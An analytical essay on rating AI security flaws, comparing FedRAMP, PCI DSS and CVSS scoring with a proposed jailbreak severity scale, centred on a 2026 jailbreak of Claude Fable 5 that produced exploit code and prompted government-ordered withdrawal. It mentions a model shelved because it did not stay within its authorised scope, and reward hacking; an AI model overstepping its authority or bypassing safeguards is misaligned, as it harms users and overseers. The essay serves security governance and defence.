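In class C, a provider has four days to act on an N4 flaw that is reachable and likely exploitable. If the provider decides that exploitation isn't likely, it has 64 days. Lowering another flaw's rating from N2 to N1 removes its deadline. Ratings also affect which flaws agencies review, because FedRAMP recommends that they generally review only overdue and accepted flaws rated above N2.

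Some of these changes are corrections. FedRAMP thinks most flaws found by scanners are unlikely to be exploitable, and a rule that ignored this would waste a lot of work. Under the older system, FedRAMP's *CSP Automated Vulnerability Risk Adjustment Framework* also gave providers a transparent way to lower a flaw from High to Moderate, giving them 60 more days to fix it. But an honest correction and one made for convenience can produce the same final score.

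FedRAMP requires providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence to the contrary, which puts the burden of proof on the provider that wants a lower rating. It also warns that deliberately or recklessly dismissing flaws as unexploitable will count against a provider's certification. That warning mostly takes effect after someone has exploited a flaw the provider dismissed.

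Mitigation gives more room to lower a finding's rating. In AIVSS, a claim of strong mitigation caps any finding at 6.7, below High. FedRAMP lets a provider stop treating a flaw as internet-reachable once something intercepts or filters the malicious input before it reaches the flaw. That is reasonable for SQL injection, where a defence can be close to complete. A filter against prompt injection is much less dependable, so before accepting that change, an auditor should ask for test results on attacks the filter's designers hadn't seen.

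The organisation can also avoid bad scores by finding fewer flaws. If each day of testing has a 20% chance of uncovering a flaw above the threshold, a company that tests for one day has an 80% chance of a clean result, while one that tests an identical system for ten days has a chance of about 11%. The second company can repair what it finds and then pass, but it spends more on testing and repairs and may release later.

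The Cyber Resilience Act has a version of this problem because it prohibits only "known" exploitable vulnerabilities in products, although it also requires manufacturers to test their products regularly. PCI DSS limits the problem by setting how often scans happen and requiring an approved vendor to do the external ones. FedRAMP requires providers to search for flaws by suitable means, which can include penetration tests and bug bounties, and to treat a failure of that search as a vulnerability itself. Its rules also cover flaws without a CVE, which its earlier guidance generally left out. An AI standard with a score threshold would need a similar requirement, such as a minimum number of attacks by testers the developer didn't choose.

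### Flaw A under different rules

Suppose an independent tester has told the shop about flaw A, its chatbot's leak of another customer's order, and the shop hasn't fixed it yet. The shop takes card payments, so it has to follow PCI DSS.

An ordinary external scan would probably miss the flaw, because it has no CVE and finding it would require opening an account and prompting the chatbot to misbehave. If the scanning vendor did assess the flaw, it would have to use CVSS 3.1, because Praetorian's list of permitted score sources doesn't include version 4.0. The same judgements as before give a score of 4.3 under version 3.1, so the shop fails by 0.3 points.

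The Attack Complexity metric could reverse that result. In CVSS version 3.1, it is High if success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control, so that the attacker can't succeed at will. An analyst might argue that the model's variable answers are such a condition. The score would then be 3.1 and the shop would pass. Low seems the better choice if the attacker can retype the message until it works, but the argument for High isn't absurd.

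| Rule | Circumstances | Result while flaw A is open |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS external scan | The scanner doesn't find the flaw | Pass |
| PCI DSS external scan | The vendor scores it with Low complexity (4.3) | Fail |
| PCI DSS external scan | The vendor scores it with High complexity (3.1) | Pass |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A supplier sells the chatbot as a product and knows of the flaw | Probably fail |
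| FedRAMP, class C | An agency uses a similar chatbot that leaks people's records | 16 days to act at N3, or 48 at N2 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | An ordinary shop chatbot | Probably doesn't apply |

The result under the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't depend on a score, since the tester has already shown that the attack works. The supplier could still claim that the real flaw is in the shop's order system, which returns any order the chatbot requests. The shop is probably outside the Act if it only runs the chatbot on its own website and doesn't sell it.

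The customers whose orders leak are in the same position in every row, but the result depends on who did the assessment, which metric they chose and whether the law covers the company.

### What to put in the audit file

A severity score can support a statement about how an organisation handled the flaws it knew about. FedRAMP's reporting rules are a good model for the supporting records. The provider reports the time and source of each detection, the time it finished its evaluation, past and current ratings, the time of each reduction and the final outcome. An auditor can check those dates against the deadlines and ask why a rating was lowered the day before a deadline.

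For an AI flaw, the file should also contain every metric choice and the reason for it, the name of whoever made the choices, and the model version. If the organisation lowered the score because of a safeguard, the file should include the tests of that safeguard and the number of attacks that got through. With this record, an auditor could reasonably sign a statement that the organisation rated every flaw reported by a certain date and repaired those scored 4.0 or above on time.

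Severity scores can't support a statement about undiscovered flaws or about harms that the scoring scheme doesn't measure. The auditor needs the test plan and the results, including failed attacks, to judge how well anyone searched for flaws.

The statement also needs an expiry condition. PCI DSS requires a new external scan after a significant change (WithPCI, *11.3.2.1 External vulnerability scans are performed after any significant change as follows*). A shop usually knows when it replaces a server, but the supplier of its chatbot's model may update the model without the shop changing anything. Unless the contract requires notice of such updates, the shop may rely on an audit of a model it no longer uses.

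## Whether a severity score should decide a release or a withdrawal

An audit usually leaves time to check the file, but on 12 June 2026 Anthropic had 90 minutes to take two AI models offline over a reported jailbreak, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The company and the US government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and had no agreed scale for rating it. Anthropic first outlined what became CJS, its cyber jailbreak scale, on the day the dispute ended.

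### From launch to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted security partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government hadn't objected.

By Thursday, researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model found software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials that evening. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

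Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. The company's source says the 90-minute demand came at 1 p.m. Eastern time and that the government gave no details of the threat. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, followed at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals anywhere access to either model without a licence. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

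Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the department's letter as an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. The law firm calls the use of such a letter for AI models unprecedented. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone, and the public lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

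On 26 June the department cleared Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls lasted 18 days, the figure given in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) put the interruption at two weeks, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* put it at roughly three. The public went without Fable 5 slightly longer than 18 days, because Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

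### Two views of what the jailbreak added

Anthropic said on 12 June that the jailbreak had revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Its later tests of more models gave the same result. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's reaction was far out of proportion to it. *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) reports her view that the research was defensive. Her opinion carries weight because she had seen the evidence, but Anthropic had given it to her, and officials had also heard from other companies.

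The administration gave a very different account. Sources told Axios that Amazon had reached portions of Mythos that pose a national security threat. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak defeated the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. An official said the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because they didn't exceed the level Mythos had set, and that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration.

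The two sides were partly measuring different things. Anthropic compared this one jailbreak's output with that of other tools, which is what CJS means by capability gain. The administration seems to have worried at least as much about the model behind the safeguard. Someone who finds one gap in a very capable model's safeguards may soon find a bigger one, and comparing outputs doesn't capture that risk.

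Jailbreaks of other models had not led to an order like the one against Fable 5, which the Washington think tank CNAS describes as the first of its kind. According to its report *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours in April. That is a much broader failure than the narrow one Anthropic acknowledged, yet GPT-5.5 was still publicly available in June. FAR.AI's tests that summer also found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Fable 5. A government that acted on how broadly a model's jailbreaks work would have had better reason to start with GPT-5.5, Grok or Gemini.

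### Rating the jailbreak on the day

If CJS had existed that Friday, the jailbreak would have scored CJS-0 on Anthropic's evidence, because scoring stops when the capability gain is zero. In the administration's view the gain was above zero, so the ratings for breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability would also have counted.

Some of Anthropic's reassurances would then have counted against it. Its officials told the government that the jailbreak was relatively simple, which points to a high rating for ease of weaponization. Discoverability is harder to rate. CNAS writes that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 but doesn't specify whether they used the same technique. If they all found the same technique independently within two days of the launch, keeping it confidential wouldn't have justified a low discoverability rating.

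Two honest assessors could therefore have ended up several levels apart, mainly because they disagreed about whether one rating was zero.

The scale would still have improved the argument, because people can test whether a less capable model produces the same output. Anthropic had already made that comparison with GPT-5.5 by Friday evening. If both sides had agreed beforehand that the comparison mattered, officials could have asked for the results that morning, or had their own staff repeat the test. They would also have needed to agree on which outputs to compare. Anthropic mentioned only the vulnerabilities in its statement that day, and added the exploit code in its account of 30 June. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to refuse to generate exploits automatically, whatever other models do. Producing the exploit code was therefore a failure of the safeguard, even though every model Anthropic tested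 could produce the same demonstration.

An agreed severity level also wouldn't have settled whether to withdraw the model. Anthropic proposes to use the scale to "calibrate" its response. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banking systems, it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Anthropic could keep that promise while leaving the model online. The government could also accept a low rating and still order a withdrawal.

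A CJS-0 rating might even have made the standoff harder to resolve, because a zero on Anthropic's own scale would have given the company another reason to see no urgency. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, and he declined. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. On that account, officials acted because of both Amazon's findings and Anthropic's response.

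### What ended the controls

The widely repeated figure of over 99% for the new classifier comes from Anthropic. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both are extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier can hardly be the only reason Fable 5 became acceptable again.

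When the classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, so an attacker who wanted only those vulnerabilities loses little when blocked. The repair matters more if the technique would also have worked on harder problems that Opus 4.8 can't solve, which is close to what the administration feared.

Lutnick instead explained the return by referring to diversion, the export-control term for goods reaching people who aren't supposed to have them. In his letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. His announcement of 30 June also mentions diversion risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5,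 Fable 5 export restrictions*. In exchange, Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW.

None of this shows how severe the department thought the jailbreak was, or how much the repair had changed its view. House members had already asked about the order in a letter of 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), in which they called it a "significant new application" of export controls. S&P Global (2026) later reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order hadn't gone through an interagency review and that the law required none. Other developers can't tell from these explanations what would trigger or end such an order, and even a disputed severity rating would have left a better record.

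### The two Astra decisions

OpenAI made two decisions in September 2026 that rested on evidence other than severity scores. One rested on the capability of its model GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI classed the model as Critical for cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. It limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The version for everyone else, which OpenAI began rolling out two days later, refuses advanced cyber requests.

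Later that month OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that it did so because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. CJS doesn't apply to such a case, because an agent may overstep its instructions while serving an ordinary user, without an attacker bypassing anything.

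Gray Swan later measured a low reward-hacking rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, but this doesn't show that OpenAI has solved this problem, because cheating on a task is different from exceeding one's authority.

Published release rules generally resemble the first Astra decision. The Frontier Model Forum describes how its member companies set cyber capability thresholds, judge whether their safeguards are sufficient and weigh the benefits to defenders. The companies don't base the release decision on the severity of an individual flaw. OWASP likewise sets no AIVSS score at which a release must stop.

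*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) proposes another kind of gate, a Minimal Standard for Safeguards that lists attacks any leading model should withstand. A developer can run the tests before launch, and a failure is hard to excuse because all the attacks are based on techniques that other developers already defend against. A pass is weaker evidence, as FAR.AI acknowledges. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that elicited help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models on which FAR.AI's search found nothing.

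Severity scores become more useful after launch. Like Fable 5, the public version of Astra relies on refusals to block access to its cyber abilities, so somebody will probably report a jailbreak of it too. OpenAI's Critical rating covers the model's capability, so it won't help anyone distinguish a trivial jailbreak from a serious one.

Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had to make the same distinction without a scale. In the model's documentation, which CNAS cites, Anthropic disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic released Fable 5 anyway, reasoning that no tester had found a universal jailbreak and that monitoring would catch misuse. A rule against releasing any model with a known jailbreak would have stopped the launch, and probably every other launch that year.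 Anthropic could at least have used a severity level to record why it considered this jailbreak acceptable.

### Who should assign the rating

Under the CJS draft, researchers send their jailbreaks to Anthropic, which reviews them and therefore judges how severe they are. That judgement affects how quickly the company has to act.

AI Frontiers argues that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to developers. Even when a report reaches the developer, the developer can dispute its importance. The journalist Will Knight reports that Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind responded to jailbreak findings by saying that not all jailbreaks are equally severe. He is right, and CJS is based on that distinction. But it is also a convenient answer from a company whose model did badly in FAR.AI's tests, unless the company publishes the ratings that support it.

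Those who report vulnerabilities have interests of their own. Amazon had invested in Anthropic, sold access to Anthropic's models and competed with other companies for cloud customers. It is now also one of the partners helping to write CJS. These interests don't make Amazon's report wrong, but an outsider couldn't have treated either Amazon or Anthropic as a neutral judge of severity.

CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency. They would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on models from other developers and rate it on four axes:

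- Universality is how many kinds of prohibited request the jailbreak works for.
- Depth is whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that an agent carries out alone.
- Unlocks is how dangerous the output is, and whether people could already get it elsewhere.
- Diffusion is how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique.

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that keeps working throughout a long agent task could do far more damage than one that produces a single answer. CJS covers depth only indirectly, through ease of weaponization.

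Using a government tester would address the complaint that developers grade themselves. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order against Anthropic, and Axios describes a long-running battle between the administration and the company. Testers may find it hard to report that a jailbreak adds nothing when their secretary has already called the model a threat. The people who rate a jailbreak should therefore not report to whoever can order a withdrawal, and they should publish their reasons where secrecy allows.

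The developer should still provide the first rating, because it can usually test a jailbreak soonest. An outside group should then repeat the comparison with other models and publish its own rating on each axis. If the two disagreed about capability gain, they would at least know which test to run next. Anthropic has promised government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. That would let CAISI set up such tests before a crisis, since a 90-minute ultimatum leaves too little time to start them.

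### What a severity level leaves out

With a fixed trigger, staff can act in an emergency without negotiating what "serious" means or waiting for senior people to agree on a public position. Anthropic is creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, but a quick alert is of limited use if nobody knows what should happen next. A developer also couldn't dismiss a finding that met the agreed level, and a government would have to explain an order over one that fell below it. One person told Axios that the June order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime", and clear levels would make such a regime less arbitrary.

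A severity score gives a rough idea of the harm from leaving a vulnerability open, but to choose well a developer also needs to know how much harm each possible response would prevent and what it would cost users. Suppose, with invented figures, that leaving a jailbreak open would cause expected harm of $10 million a day, and that taking the model offline would cost its users $4 million a day. Withdrawal would be better than doing nothing. But if a crude temporary filter would stop 90% of the harm and cost users $1 million a day in refused requests, the remaining harm and the refusals would together cost $2 million a day, half as much as withdrawal.

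Withdrawing a model can cause major disruption. Anthropic said the order affected a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Some of them were defenders, and Axios reported that the loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of US allies. Nobody depends on a model before launch, so a developer can reasonably delay a release over a finding that wouldn't justify a withdrawal. A single severity threshold for both decisions would therefore be either too strict for withdrawals or too lax for releases.

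Low ratings are more useful than high ones in deciding whether to withdraw a model. If thorough testing finds that a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and withdrawing the model would prevent almost no harm. That is a strong reason not to withdraw it over that jailbreak. A high rating shows that the jailbreak needs an urgent response, but a filter or a restriction on some users may be enough.

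The moving baseline causes another problem for recalls. If a competitor released an equally capable but unprotected model while the original was withdrawn, the capability gain could fall to zero, and a rule tied to the severity level would let the original return unrepaired. Users who saw the lower rating would assume that someone had fixed the jailbreak.

A severity level should automatically trigger quick, reversible steps, such as a temporary filter and a call to outside testers. Named people should still decide whether to withdraw the model, and they also have to consider its capabilities, the alternatives and the users who would lose access.

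### Agreeing the actions in advance

CNAS lists four possible responses by the developer or the government, from mildest to most drastic: patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more widely, limiting access to people with verified identities, and ending public access. It says higher risk should bring a stronger and faster response, but doesn't assign responses to particular ratings.

The preparation matters as much as the list, because a developer that wants a way to restrict access in an emergency without cutting off everyone has to build it beforehand. The June order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no way to verify nationality, so it could comply only by cutting off all users.

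Existing company policies don't fill the gap. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, assessed the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria. They found the commitments too vague to predict what a company would decide or to judge its planned responses. A severity scale with no actions attached would have the same weakness. An agreed plan for CJS could look like this:

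| Level | Automatic first step | Further decision |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | Try the technique on harder tasks | None, if the rating stays at zero |
| CJS-1 or 2 | Schedule a repair and tell the reporter the date | Outside review if the reporter disputes the level |
| CJS-3 | Install a temporary filter within a day and notify CAISI | Whether to limit some functions to verified users |
| CJS-4 | Install a temporary filter and limit the affected functions within hours | Whether to withdraw the model, with written reasons within a day |

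These deadlines are only illustrative. The plan would also need a rule for the hours before anyone has confirmed the level. If the developer had to assume the worst, any reporter could get a model restricted with an exaggerated claim, but if it could assume zero, it would have little reason to hurry. It could instead act on the higher of the two claimed levels, using only steps it can reverse the same day. This would limit the damage from assuming too high or too low a level.

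Developers and governments could check whether the plan works by keeping a public record of each incident. The record should include the first rating and who gave it, any later change, the time until the first action, the number of legitimate requests that the repair blocked, and any known misuse. If first ratings often moved by two levels after outside testing, they would be too unreliable to trigger anything disruptive. If developers' ratings usually rose when outsiders repeated the tests, developers should lose the right to give the first rating.

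Evidence that a drastic step was necessary will be harder to get. A withdrawal that prevents an attack leaves the same public record as a pointless one, but logs can help distinguish them. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days, so at the end of June it could still have searched for anyone who used the technique between the launch and the shutdown. A plan should require such a search before the logs expire and have an outsider confirm the result.

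Serious jailbreaks may also be too rare to show quickly how often they lead to misuse. If none of ten High-rated jailbreaks led to misuse, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. In the meantime, assessors could rate past cases using the evidence available on the first day and compare their ratings with later test results. Amazon's report and the UK institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would be good cases to start with, since only Amazon's report led to a withdrawal.
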